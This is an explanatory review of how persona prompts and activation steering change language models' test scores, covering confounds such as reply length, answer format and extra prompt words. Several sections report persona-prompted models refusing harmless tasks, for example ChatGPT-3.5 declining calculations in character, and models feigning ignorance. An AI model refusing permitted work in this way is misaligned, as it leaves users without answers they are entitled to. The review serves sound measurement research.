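# Persona prompts and activation steering as ways to measure how a persona affects a language model's capability

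## Persona prompts, steering and the difference between capability and score

A persona prompt is text in a language model's input that tells the model who to be, for example "You are an introverted person". Activation steering aims for a similar change of character without changing the text, by altering the model's activations, which are numbers it computes as it runs. Developers use personas mostly to set a chatbot's tone. Researchers also use them to study whether personality affects how well a model reasons, because both methods can change a model's scores on standard tests of mathematics, logic and knowledge. Researchers disagree about how much of that change reflects what the model can do and how much reflects only how it writes its answers.

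*BIG5-CHAT* (2024), a paper on giving language models human personality traits, includes a test of Llama 3 70B Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model got 80.6% of the problems right with no persona, 33.5% with the line "You are a person with low extraversion" in the prompt, and 80.8% with "high" in place of "low". The model did adopt the low-extraversion persona, as the line lowered its extraversion score on a personality questionnaire from 3.3 to 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

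Other results in the same paper make it hard to believe that the 47-point difference means a model playing an introvert is worse at maths. After fine-tuning for low extraversion (further training that changes the model's parameters), its GSM8K score went up, to 86.7% with one training method and 90.4% with another, though those models also had a prompt naming the trait. On MathQA, a different maths test, the model scored 33.3% with the low-extraversion prompt and 32.3% with the high-extraversion prompt, against 39.0% with no persona. On the smaller 8B version of Llama 3, the order of the two personas on GSM8K reverses, with 57.1% for low extraversion and 40.0% for high, against 64.7% with no persona.

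There are also more mundane explanations. A model playing an introvert may write shorter replies and skip the working it needs to reach the right number. It may deflect the question. It may also reach the right number but state it in a form that the marking program misses, because *BIG5-CHAT* marked GSM8K by exact match, which gives credit only when the extracted answer is identical to the reference answer. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the scores alone. The models are also old by now, so the case illustrates a measurement problem but provides little evidence about how current systems behave.

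### What steering changes inside a model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including the instructions, the question and any persona line. The model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A persona line is therefore part of the input to every later prediction, including those that produce the answer.

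A language model processes its input through a stack of layers to make a prediction. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay fixed while it runs, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each text. The main channel for activations is the residual stream, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes as the representation passed between layers. The residual stream holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds an update to that list.

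Part of each layer is a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time, and its units are the neurons that matter for this subject. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, define a neuron by a single column of learned weights followed by a fixed non-linear function. In symbols, the activation of neuron *i* is

a_i = σ(h · w_i)

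where h is the list of numbers that reaches the feed-forward network for one token, w_i is the neuron's column of weights, and σ is a curve that lets large positive sums through and squashes most negative ones towards zero. A neuron thus has one activation per token. Deng and colleagues give the example of neuron 12,975 in the 15th layer of Llama 3 8B. While the model wrote as an agreeable person, most of this neuron's values were above zero. While it wrote as a disagreeable one, most were below.

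Interpretability researchers have spent years cataloguing what can be read off a model's activations, but these findings are only correlations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that it takes care to decide what the presence of information in a network proves. To find out whether an activation affects the model's output, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

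Steering does exactly this: it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights and the prompt as they were. Some authors use the word for prompting too, as *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) points out before restricting it to changes in activations, and the narrow sense is the useful one here. One way to steer is to raise or suppress chosen neurons. Another is to add a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations, to the residual stream:

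h′ = h + αv

Here v is the vector, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have found such vectors.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the researchers built a steering vector by averaging the model's activations over the test items that produced the behaviour they wanted to explain, subtracting the average over the other items, and scaling the result to length one. While the model wrote, they added α times this vector at layer 40 for every token. The software always took the most probable next token, so any difference between two runs came from α. The control run used α = 0.

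Steering is useful for studying personality and reasoning because the steered and unsteered models receive the same text, so the wording of a persona prompt can't explain a difference between them. But later layers still process the altered activations, and the effects may go beyond the intended trait. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* cites several earlier papers that found steering fragile and very sensitive to the strength of the intervention.

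### Capability, score and confound

A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions. A model that solves a problem when it has room to write out the steps is capable of solving it, even if it fails when prompted to reply in one word. A score, such as the 33.5% above, is the share of test items that count as correct under a given prompt, answer format and marking rule.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, although users care about whether a system can do mathematics, not about any particular maths benchmark. He also points to studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or paraphrasing a question, drastically changed the results. Psychologists have long used the term construct validity for the question of whether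 a test measures what it is supposed to measure. What justifies inferring a capability from a test result is contested, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three influential accounts.

A model's score can vary while its capability stays the same, even with no persona involved. *BIG5-CHAT* reports 64.7% on GSM8K for plain Llama 3 8B Instruct. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.18% for the same model on the same test. The model's ability at school maths was presumably the same in both studies. The studies differed at least in their marking, because Chen and colleagues used a looser rule for extracting the answer from the reply.

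A baseline score, from the same model on the same items with no persona prompt or steering, can also mislead. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, *BIG5-CHAT* reports that plain Llama 3 70B scored 27.0%. The model scored 60.0% when told it was a person with high openness and 59.9% when told it had low openness. Since opposite personas raised the score about equally, openness can't be the reason for the rise. It's also unlikely that either prompt taught the model any common sense. Far more likely, the model already had the ability and the plain prompt failed to elicit it.

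A confound is something that changes along with the factor under study and can itself produce the observed effect. If a persona line makes replies shorter, and shorter replies contain more arithmetic errors, length is a confound. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that influences unrelated to what a test measures may help or hinder performance and are hard to detect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the general difficulty in *More Than Just Style*: each of a model's outputs reflects its basic capabilities, the instructions in the prompt and its underlying behavioural preferences all at once. Their data also provide a contrast to the opening example. They told models to favour either logic and consistency or empathy and personal values, and the GSM8K scores of two models with 3 billion parameters changed by less than 2 points. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions,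 the same kind of prompt lowered one of those models' scores by as much as 5.65 points. Whether a persona prompt hurts a score evidently depends heavily on the prompt, the model and the test.

### The Big Five and the tests

Most experiments in this area borrow their personas from the Big Five, a standard model that describes human personality along five dimensions:

- openness (curiosity, imagination)
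- conscientiousness (self-discipline, order)
- extraversion (sociability, energy)
- agreeableness (kindness, cooperation)
- neuroticism (anxiety, emotional instability)

Each trait has a high and a low pole, so an introverted persona is at the low pole of extraversion. Psychologists measure these traits in people with questionnaires, and researchers give the same questionnaires to language models to check whether a persona has taken effect. Trait names vary slightly between questionnaires. The one in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), for example, uses "negative emotionality" instead of "neuroticism".

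Six tests recur, and Chen and colleagues used all of them. The item counts are theirs.

| Test | What it contains | Items |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length | 541 |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems with a numerical answer | 1,319 |
| BBH | Multi-step reasoning puzzles of many kinds | 6,511 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 |
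| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions across academic and professional subjects | 12,032 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the sciences | 448 |

Style can affect these scores in different ways. IFEval tests the form of the reply, so a persona that makes a model wordier could change which items it passes without changing its reasoning. On GSM8K, form matters only if it disrupts the working or the extraction of the final number.

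### A claim in two halves

Chen and colleagues write that earlier methods of building personas, prompting and fine-tuning, were "mainly affecting style rather than cognition". They also worry that persona prompts introduce confounds. They conclude that a causal test of personality and reasoning should intervene on the model's internal representations, so they steered neurons using the method of Deng and colleagues.

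The argument joins two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a persona prompt changes how a model sounds but has little effect on how it reasons. Testing this requires comparing the model's answers to the same questions with and without the persona, while either controlling or measuring length, format and refusals. Chen and colleagues tested a baseline and ten steered conditions, one for each pole of each trait, but no persona prompts, so they rely on cited papers for the first claim.

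*BIG5-CHAT* reports a fall from 80.6% to 33.5%, which is too large to dismiss as a change in tone. It could still be a matter of style, if the persona's manner of answering lowered the score, but showing that would require examining the replies, and a citation isn't enough. The claim that personas change only style looks weaker for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained models towards a "thinking" or a "feeling" personality and then gave them indirect replies to interpret. Before training, one model labelled 23.9% of the replies unclear. The thinking version labelled 2.7% unclear, and the feeling version 72.4%. That is a change in judgement rather than tone. Yet on the tests of basic capability, 22 of the 24 changes from training were smaller than 1.2 percentage points. "Style or cognition" seems too coarse a choice for this result, since a model can become more likely to commit to an interpretation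 without getting better or worse at maths.

The second claim is that, because steering leaves the prompt unchanged, a change in score shows how the trait affects reasoning. Chen and colleagues used the same items and settings for each steered run as for its baseline, with no randomness in the choice of tokens. They argue that any deviation in performance must therefore come from the induced persona. They report gains on instruction-following and frequent losses on reasoning.

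The design shows that the intervention caused the change, but not that the trait did. Pushing thousands of neurons away from their usual values might damage a model's reasoning whether or not those neurons have anything to do with personality. Ruling that out requires a comparison with disturbances of similar size that are unrelated to the trait. Steering can also change a model's style, even when the prompt stays the same. When Deng and colleagues read their steered models' replies, they found that the neurotic model sounded anxious and unsure of its explanations, which they thought made its answers less accurate. The conscientious model explained its answers in detail and did better on every task, so tone and length still changed along with the score.

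## Why one persona prompt changes several things at once

A persona prompt can change a test score in at least five ways:

- tone and length (the model writes a shorter, chattier or less confident reply, and may leave out working)
- staying in character (the model declines, hedges, defers to others or feigns ignorance because the character would)
- answer format (the model puts the answer in a form that the marking program misses, or ignores a constraint such as a word limit)
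- extra words (the prompt is longer than before, which can shift the output whatever the words mean)
- reasoning (the model works the problem out differently)

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from the persona line to each of these five, and another from each of them to the score. A claim about capability requires that the persona affect the score through reasoning. For example, introversion makes a model worse at maths only if the introverted persona lowers the score by leading the model to work out the problems less well, rather than by making its replies curt or its answers unreadable to the marker.

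The real graph also has an arrow from length to reasoning, because many models reason by writing out their steps. Extra words differ from the other factors because they are part of the prompt, not the reply. They can alter length, format or reasoning whatever trait the persona line names.

Someone building a tutoring app may not need to separate these effects. If the persona makes the tutor decline questions, pupils go without answers whatever the cause, so the total drop in score is the right measure. Separating the effects matters when someone claims that the persona changed what the model can do.

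There is evidence that the paths other than reasoning have a substantial effect. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 the persona of a physically disabled person, and 58% of its errors were questions it declined to answer. One typical reply was an apology that, as a physically disabled person, it couldn't perform calculations. When the researchers asked the same model directly, it answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

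How much staying in character matters depends heavily on the model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried 15 demographic personas on 16 models and counted false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B only 0.10%. Gemma 2, however, refused more than the first Gemma. Overall, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona.

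As for format, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, rewrote real users' requests into pairs that differed only in whether they assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist. With the role, all eight models obeyed explicit constraints less often, by 17 to 30 points, but most of them showed more expert depth. Extra words are the most likely explanation for the rise in CommonsenseQA scores that *BIG5-CHAT* reports under opposite personas.

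To argue for steering, Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that personas can make a model more compliant and socially appropriate, possibly at the expense of reasoning or factual consistency. Steering removes the extra words from the prompt, but it can still change the model's behavior in these other ways.

### Compound treatments and information equivalence

A compound treatment is an intervention that changes several things at once, so researchers can't attribute the outcome to any one of them. Social scientists face this problem in survey experiments, where they randomly vary a detail of a text and compare how people respond. Randomisation ensures that the text caused the difference in responses, but not that the detail the researcher had in mind did, because readers infer other things from that detail.

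Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a name to the missing assumption. Let Z be the version of the text that a respondent reads (1 or 0), D the respondent's belief about the attribute under study, and B the respondent's beliefs about everything in the background. The two versions are information equivalent if

B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every respondent i

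Information equivalence means that switching the text doesn't change each person's background beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues relate this to the exclusion restriction, a standard condition in statistics for using a random nudge to study something that researchers can't assign directly. It requires that the nudge affect the outcome only through that thing. If information equivalence fails, the measured effect need not have any relationship to the effect of D.

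Dafoe and colleagues' main test used 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. One version called the country a democracy and the other said it wasn't. The researchers then ran placebo tests, which check for effects where there should be none. They asked readers what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. Readers of the "democracy" version were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country that was allied with the United States. The researchers had expected this because they thought readers know which attributes go together in the real world and update their beliefs accordingly.

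A language model learns from text in which attributes go together, so we should expect that changing one attribute in a prompt will also change what the model assumes about others. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this in GPT-4o mini. They told the model that it was a customer in a grocery shop looking at one of 40 products, and varied the price from zero to twice the usual amount. As the price rose, the model gave higher answers for what the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. The higher price implied a different shop and a fresher product, so the experiment no longer varied price alone. Human respondents to a matching survey bought less as the price rose, whereas the model's purchases rose at first and then fell.

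Spelling out the background only partly solved this problem when Dafoe and colleagues tried it. They stated the country's trade, alliances and military strength. Readers' beliefs became more alike on those points and closely related ones, but still differed on region, wealth, religion, race and oil. Asking readers to treat the scenario as abstract didn't help.

Adding details to a prompt can also make a language model's simulation less accurate. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival product, their simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the rival, which is not how people shop. In another test, they increased the number of variables describing each simulated person from 14 to 30 in twelve stages, and the predictions got better at first and then worse. A researcher studying people can adjust for such variables after collecting the data, but details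 in a prompt are present while the model produces the data, and the model may give them too much weight.

Suppose a researcher worries that telling a model it is "introverted" will also make its answers terse, and so adds "but you explain your answers fully". This may fix the length, but it doesn't remove the other traits the model associates with introverts, such as being bookish or anxious. It also adds an emphasis on explaining that the original prompt didn't have.

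Dafoe and colleagues had the most success with a story in which chance decided the attribute. In both versions, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one, the president died and the army took over; in the other, the president survived and the country remained a democracy. Because chance decided the outcome, readers had less reason to infer anything about the country's past, and their background beliefs differed much less between the versions. A persona prompt could similarly tell the model that a lottery had assigned it the trait. That might weaken inferences about the character's other traits, but a character assigned introversion by lottery can still give very short answers.

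This last point is separate from information equivalence, because even if a persona line changed only the trait, we would not know how the trait affected the score. Length, refusals and format are mediators, variables that lie between a cause and its outcome. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes designs that provide or withhold information about a mediator. These designs can identify the controlled direct effect, among other quantities, which is the effect that remains when the mediator stays fixed. For a persona, this would mean holding length, format and willingness to answer at the same level with and without the persona, and measuring how much of the change in score remains. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this approach needs an assumption much like information equivalence, namely that whatever the researcher does to fix the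 mediator changes nothing else.

Checking that the persona took effect doesn't solve either problem. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, describe a model's behaviour as a joint distribution over many scores, which a prompt can shift from its starting point. This description suits personas because it allows all the scores to move together. Their benchmark, however, measures each prompt only on the trait it targets. It tests a conscientious persona with statements about conscientiousness, so it can't detect side effects on, say, agreeableness. Miehling and colleagues also found that many models start out skewed towards one pole of a trait and are easier to push one way than the other, so two opposite personas may differ in how far they move the model as well as in which direction.

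Persona prompts are also often ambiguous. Gui and Toubia call a way of prompting ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. For example, given "You are a person with primary school education. Solve this equation", the model could solve the equation and explain it simply, or it could give the answer such a person would probably give, which may be wrong. One of the three instructions Gupta and colleagues gave the model was that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". A low score under that instruction reveals the model's assumptions about disabled or religious people, which is what they wanted to study. It is poor evidence that the model has become less able to reason, because a model that follows the instruction perfectly will leave out anything it predicts the character wouldn't know.

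### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. With no persona, the model answers all of them and gets 700 right. With the persona it scores 620. Someone reads the replies and finds that the model

- declined 50 questions that it had got right without the persona
- gave 20 right answers in a form that the marking program couldn't parse
- made 10 more errors, on balance, among the remaining questions

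| | No persona | Persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked right, out of all 1,000 | 700 (70.0%) | 620 (62.0%) | −8 points |
| Right in content, out of the 950 answered both times | 650 (68.4%) | 640 (67.4%) | about −1 point |

The score fell by 8 points. Refusals account for 5 of those points and parsing failures for 2. On the questions that the model answered both times, correct content fell by only about 1 point, which could be due to worse reasoning, shorter working or the extra words.

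Dropping the 50 declined questions from the persona's results alone leaves the persona with a harder test, because the model could answer all 50 without the persona. Comparing 640 out of 950 with 700 out of 1,000 gives 67.4% against 70.0%, a fall of 2.6 points, which is more than twice the like-for-like figure.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the model had instead declined 50 questions that it got wrong without the persona, and still made 10 net new errors. It would have 690 right out of 950, or 72.6%. The baseline got 700 of the same 950 right, or 73.7%, so the persona did about 1 point worse. Comparing 72.6% with the baseline's 70.0% on the full set would make the persona look like an improvement.

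To compare each pair of personas fairly, Gupta and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered under both. The gaps shrank where refusals had been common, but large ones remained, so refusals didn't fully explain them.

Even the fair comparison covers only the 950 questions the model answered. Had it tried the other 50 in character, it might have got all of them right or none, so the fall in correct content over the whole test is somewhere between 1 point and 6. A model may well decline the very questions the persona would have made it get wrong, in which case the comparison understates the harm the persona does.

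The persona could have produced the net loss of 10 by spoiling 10 answers and repairing none, or by spoiling 40 and repairing 30. In the first case, the loss is about three times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. In the second, it's only 1.2 times, which could easily be noise. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper publishes only the two totals.

All of this depends on telling refusals from answers. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a program that counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "no,". They note that it may have missed some refusals. It could also count an answer as a refusal, since a shy character might write "Sorry, I'm not much of a talker, but it's 42". *Persistent Personas?* (2025) handles this better with a rubric that counts a reply as a refusal only if it clearly expresses unwillingness or inability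 to do the task. An answer in a character's voice counts as an answer, even if it is sarcastic or criticises the question. Unlike a list of opening words, though, the rubric requires a reader who understands the reply.

### What prompt-only controls can fix

Researchers who have no access to a model's activations can still narrow down the cause. The simplest step is to word the persona in several ways. Gupta and colleagues tried ten instructions, chose three that worked and differed in language, and averaged over them and over three runs of each. This guards against a result that depends on one odd phrase. With one of the three instructions alone, for example, the average fall for the physically disabled persona was 53%, compared with 40% across all three. But averaging doesn't remove unwanted inferences that follow from the meaning the paraphrases share. "Introverted", "shy and quiet" and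 "prefers to be alone" all suggest short replies, so averaging over them leaves the effect of reply length in place.

Irrelevant personas control for the effect of adding words to the prompt. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine models personas that consisted of just a name or a favourite colour, which shouldn't matter on a maths test. Some scores fell by almost 30 percentage points. That was the drop for the worst persona in a set, so chance alone would produce some decline, but far less than 30 points. Any study that finds an introverted persona lowers a model's score by 5 points should therefore measure how much "Your favorite color is green" lowers the same model's score on the same test. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also reviewed 21 earlier papers and found that some lacked even a condition with no persona.

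Even an irrelevant persona can carry associations. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a welfare applicant was called either Emily or Latoya, and the name changed what readers believed about the applicant's background. Names such as Gustavo and Fatima, both listed in *Principled Personas*, presumably carry associations for a language model too. A favourite colour is less likely to do so, but it gives the model hardly anything to act out. If "introverted" lowers performance more than "green", the cause may be having to change behaviour at all, rather than introversion in particular. "Extraverted" is therefore a useful second control, since it also requires a change of behaviour and takes about as many words.

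Researchers can match the length of the prompts or of the replies. Padding the baseline prompt with neutral text until it is as long as the persona prompt is easy and removes one difference, though the padding adds content of its own. Matching replies is harder. A researcher can ask for about 150 words in both conditions, but this adds an instruction that the persona may make the model less likely to follow. Comparing only replies that happen to be of similar length has the same problem as dropping refusals, because hard questions tend to get longer replies and the two sets of questions may no longer match. Some effects remain after such controls, including the gain in expert depth that Ji and colleagues found. When a score recovers after length matching, the persona may have changed only the style, or it may have harmed the reasoning by cutting the working short.

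Lenient answer extraction is the easiest control to recommend. In the example above, it would recover the 20 unparsed answers without changing the prompt. It can't recover an answer that the model never gave. It can also wrongly credit a number that the model mentioned and then rejected, so it's worth checking a sample by hand. It is unsuitable for tests of form such as IFEval, where Chen and colleagues rightly used a strict marker.

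Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce refusals by adding "Don't refuse to answer the question" to the persona, but this barely narrowed the gaps between personas. Giving the persona relevant expertise, for example by turning "a physically disabled person" into "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, worked much better, but it also replaced the persona under study with another one. Restricting the answer format can also help. In the offensiveness task of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, Llama 3 8B refused 54.64% of the time when it could answer freely, compared with 23.45% across all formats, some of which told it to reply with only a label. However, a model that may write only a label can't write out its reasoning, which could lower its score on tasks that take several steps.

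A more promising idea is to tell the model what the experiment is about, which Gui and Toubia call unblinding. They told the models that the prices were random, and this reduced the prediction error of every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. In a persona test, the prompt could explain that the character should affect only the manner of the reply and that a marker will check whether the answer is correct. This would make clear that the model shouldn't imitate the character's ignorance, but the character's manner could still affect its reasoning.

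The unblinding experiment also changes two things at once. The blinded prompt gave the model the role of a customer, while the unblinded prompt gave it the role of an expert in predicting customer behaviour and also described the random prices. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change of persona. A cleaner test would use the same role in both prompts and add the description of the prices only to the unblinded one.

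## What persona prompts do to accuracy on tests with fixed answers

Early research on role prompts reported large gains in accuracy. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 a suitable role for each of 12 reasoning tests. For the maths tests, they told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher and that the user was one of its students. They sampled several replies to this message, kept the one that best captured the role, and placed the message and that reply before every question. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on Last Letter, where the model must join the last letters of several words.

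Most of the improvement came from three tests on which ChatGPT-3.5 didn't write out its working by default: Last Letter, Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up after these flips?) and a test of tracking objects as people swap them. The role raised accuracy by an average of 41 points on these and by about 3 points on the other nine. Kong and colleagues concluded that a role acts as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning. But a prompt without a persona can also trigger it. "Let's think step by step" did better than the role on Coin Flip (98.8% against 89.4%) and object tracking (73.5% against 67.7%), although it did much worse on Last Letter (53.2% against 84.2%).

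Some roles also included help with the task. The Last Letter role explained what the model had to do with the letters. For object tracking, the model played a recorder who would "fully record the whole process", which amounts to an instruction to write out the steps.

The gains of 10.3 points on AQuA and 8.5 points on SVAMP, another maths test, are harder to explain by the role making the model write out its working. The model already did so on both tests, and asking it to think step by step added no more than a point. The role may have improved the working, or the model may have responded to the prompt's statement that this teacher always teaches maths problems correctly.

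*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that roles still help across tasks and model sizes. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed "expert" from the role or replaced it with "amateur". The drop with "amateur" could come from the model playing the role faithfully, since amateurs make mistakes. The paper also raises the question of whether role prompts are still worth using on models trained to reason at length by default. If the early gains came mostly from extra reasoning steps, they should be smaller on such models.

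### Testing 162 roles on factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested roles on a much larger scale. They gave nine open-weight models 2,410 questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The models answered under 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships, such as mother or friend. The researchers then used a regression across models to compare each role with a prompt that contained only the question.

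No role significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without one. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. None of the 162 roles significantly changed Qwen2.5's accuracy in either its 7-billion or 72-billion-parameter version, while several lowered Llama 3 70B's. Telling a model whom it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer") worked slightly better than telling it who it was.

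Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rises a lot if they pick the best role for each question after seeing the results. This gain could arise by chance even if no role helps, so it doesn't show that each question has a right role. If roles just change the model's answer at random when it is unsure, at least one of the 162 roles will usually produce the right answer. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, including with trained classifiers, their predictions were often no better than choosing at random.

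That pattern suggests that roles change many individual answers and that the changes roughly cancel out. A flat average is therefore equally consistent with noise and with a model that reasons differently under each role, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested whether the variation is just language models' usual sensitivity to wording. They gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in every model and on all five datasets, which covered factual questions and questions about values. So the content of a persona matters as well as its phrasing. But that content includes everything a model associates with the persona, such as how the person talks and which questions they would decline, so this control can't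 isolate the persona's effect on reasoning.

### Three requirements for a well-behaved persona

Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found that irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour could lower a score by almost 30 points, asked what a persona ought to do to accuracy. Let M(p, T) be a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) its accuracy with no persona. The advantage of the persona is

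Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

They set three requirements:

- Expertise advantage: an expert in the subject of the task should have an advantage of zero or more.
- Robustness: among personas that are irrelevant to the task, even the lowest advantage should be zero.
- Fidelity: accuracy should rise with relevant attributes, such as the persona's level of education. The measure is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when accuracy puts the personas in the expected order and −1 when it reverses that order.

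Fidelity fits awkwardly with measuring capability, because a model can satisfy it by making deliberate mistakes in character.

The researchers tested nine models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks with a moderately specialised expert persona. With very specialised expert personas, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

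Gemma 2 27B also wrote the specialised personas after reading each question, so a persona could contain a hint. For example, one task asks the model to answer from a passage that contradicts the facts. In the sample personas for that task, the most specialised expert was described as good at applying information from text passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is what the task requires. Gains from such a persona may come from that instruction.

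On average, relevant attributes had tiny effects. Each extra level of education added 0.7 points of accuracy, each extra level of specialisation added 0.8, and each step closer to the task's subject added 0.2.

Irrelevant names and colours changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The lower end of that range could be due to chance, because the robustness measure takes the worst of six colours or twelve names. If each colour independently had a 2.5% chance of producing a spurious significant drop, about 14% of tasks would show one. This can't explain the upper end. A regression that used all the names and colours, not just the worst, also found a significant average drop.

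On 3% to 14% of tasks, by contrast, every irrelevant persona in the set scored higher than no persona. When Gustavo and eleven other names all improve maths scores, the improvement can't come from anything specific to one name. As with the CommonsenseQA scores in *BIG5-CHAT*, the most likely explanation is that the plain prompt didn't elicit the model's full ability and almost any addition helped.

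The drops of almost 30 points are harder to interpret because the researchers extracted answers with text patterns, which could count replies in an unexpected form as wrong. A name or a favourite colour seems more likely to cause a drop that large by changing the form of the answer than by worsening the reasoning, but confirming this would require reading the replies.

They also tried to prevent the drops. One method added a rule that attributes irrelevant to the task shouldn't influence reasoning or the quality of the output. Another had the model answer without a persona first and then revise its answer in character. Both made the irrelevant personas less harmful in the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but backfired on smaller ones. Telling a small model that only its manner should change may therefore not fix a persona experiment.

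### Accuracy when the model writes nothing

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) scored MMLU without having the model write a reply. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and counted the most probable letter as its answer. This rules out most of the ways a persona can change a score without changing the reasoning, such as making the model refuse, ramble or give its answer in a form that a program misreads.

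In Hu and colleagues' main comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6% at baseline to 68.0% with a persona of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. They suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts.

The results for individual models suggest that expertise was at most a minor factor. The last column averages over all 12 personas in the study, including a writer, a critic and a safety monitor.

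| Model | Baseline | Persona matched to the subject | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Hu and colleagues had no expert persona for social sciences or for MMLU's "other" category, so they used a helpful assistant as the matched persona for both. With Qwen2.5 7B, the expert personas didn't change accuracy, which stayed at 68.3% in science and technology and 63.6% in the humanities. The whole loss in accuracy came from the two categories that used the helpful assistant. This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, at least for this model.

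The helpful assistant prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 77.3% to 21.8% in social sciences, but only from 74.2% to 68.0% in the "other" category. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. It is more plausible that the prompt distorted the probabilities of the answer letters, for instance by making one letter the most likely whatever the question, than that a request to be helpful erased the model's knowledge of social science and spared most of the rest. Scoring by probability avoids the confounds of written replies, but it is open to this distortion.

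For the baseline, Hu and colleagues kept the default system prompts of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the text that precedes a conversation. Qwen2.5's default describes it as a helpful assistant, so its baseline already included a persona. Emptying Llama's default prompt, without adding a persona, lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to 64.0%. Persona prompts may therefore lower accuracy partly because they replace text that the model was trained with.

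Even a clear drop on this test would be evidence about recall more than reasoning, because the model must choose a letter at once, without working anything out. The paper's evidence on reasoning comes from MT-Bench, where another model marks written replies from 1 to 10. Mistral's score for maths fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with a mathematician persona. Asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without the persona. With the persona, it made an error in its working, counting nine outcomes that total less than 3 when there is only one. But the average maths score over all 12 personas was almost as low, at 6.54, and the category has only ten questions.

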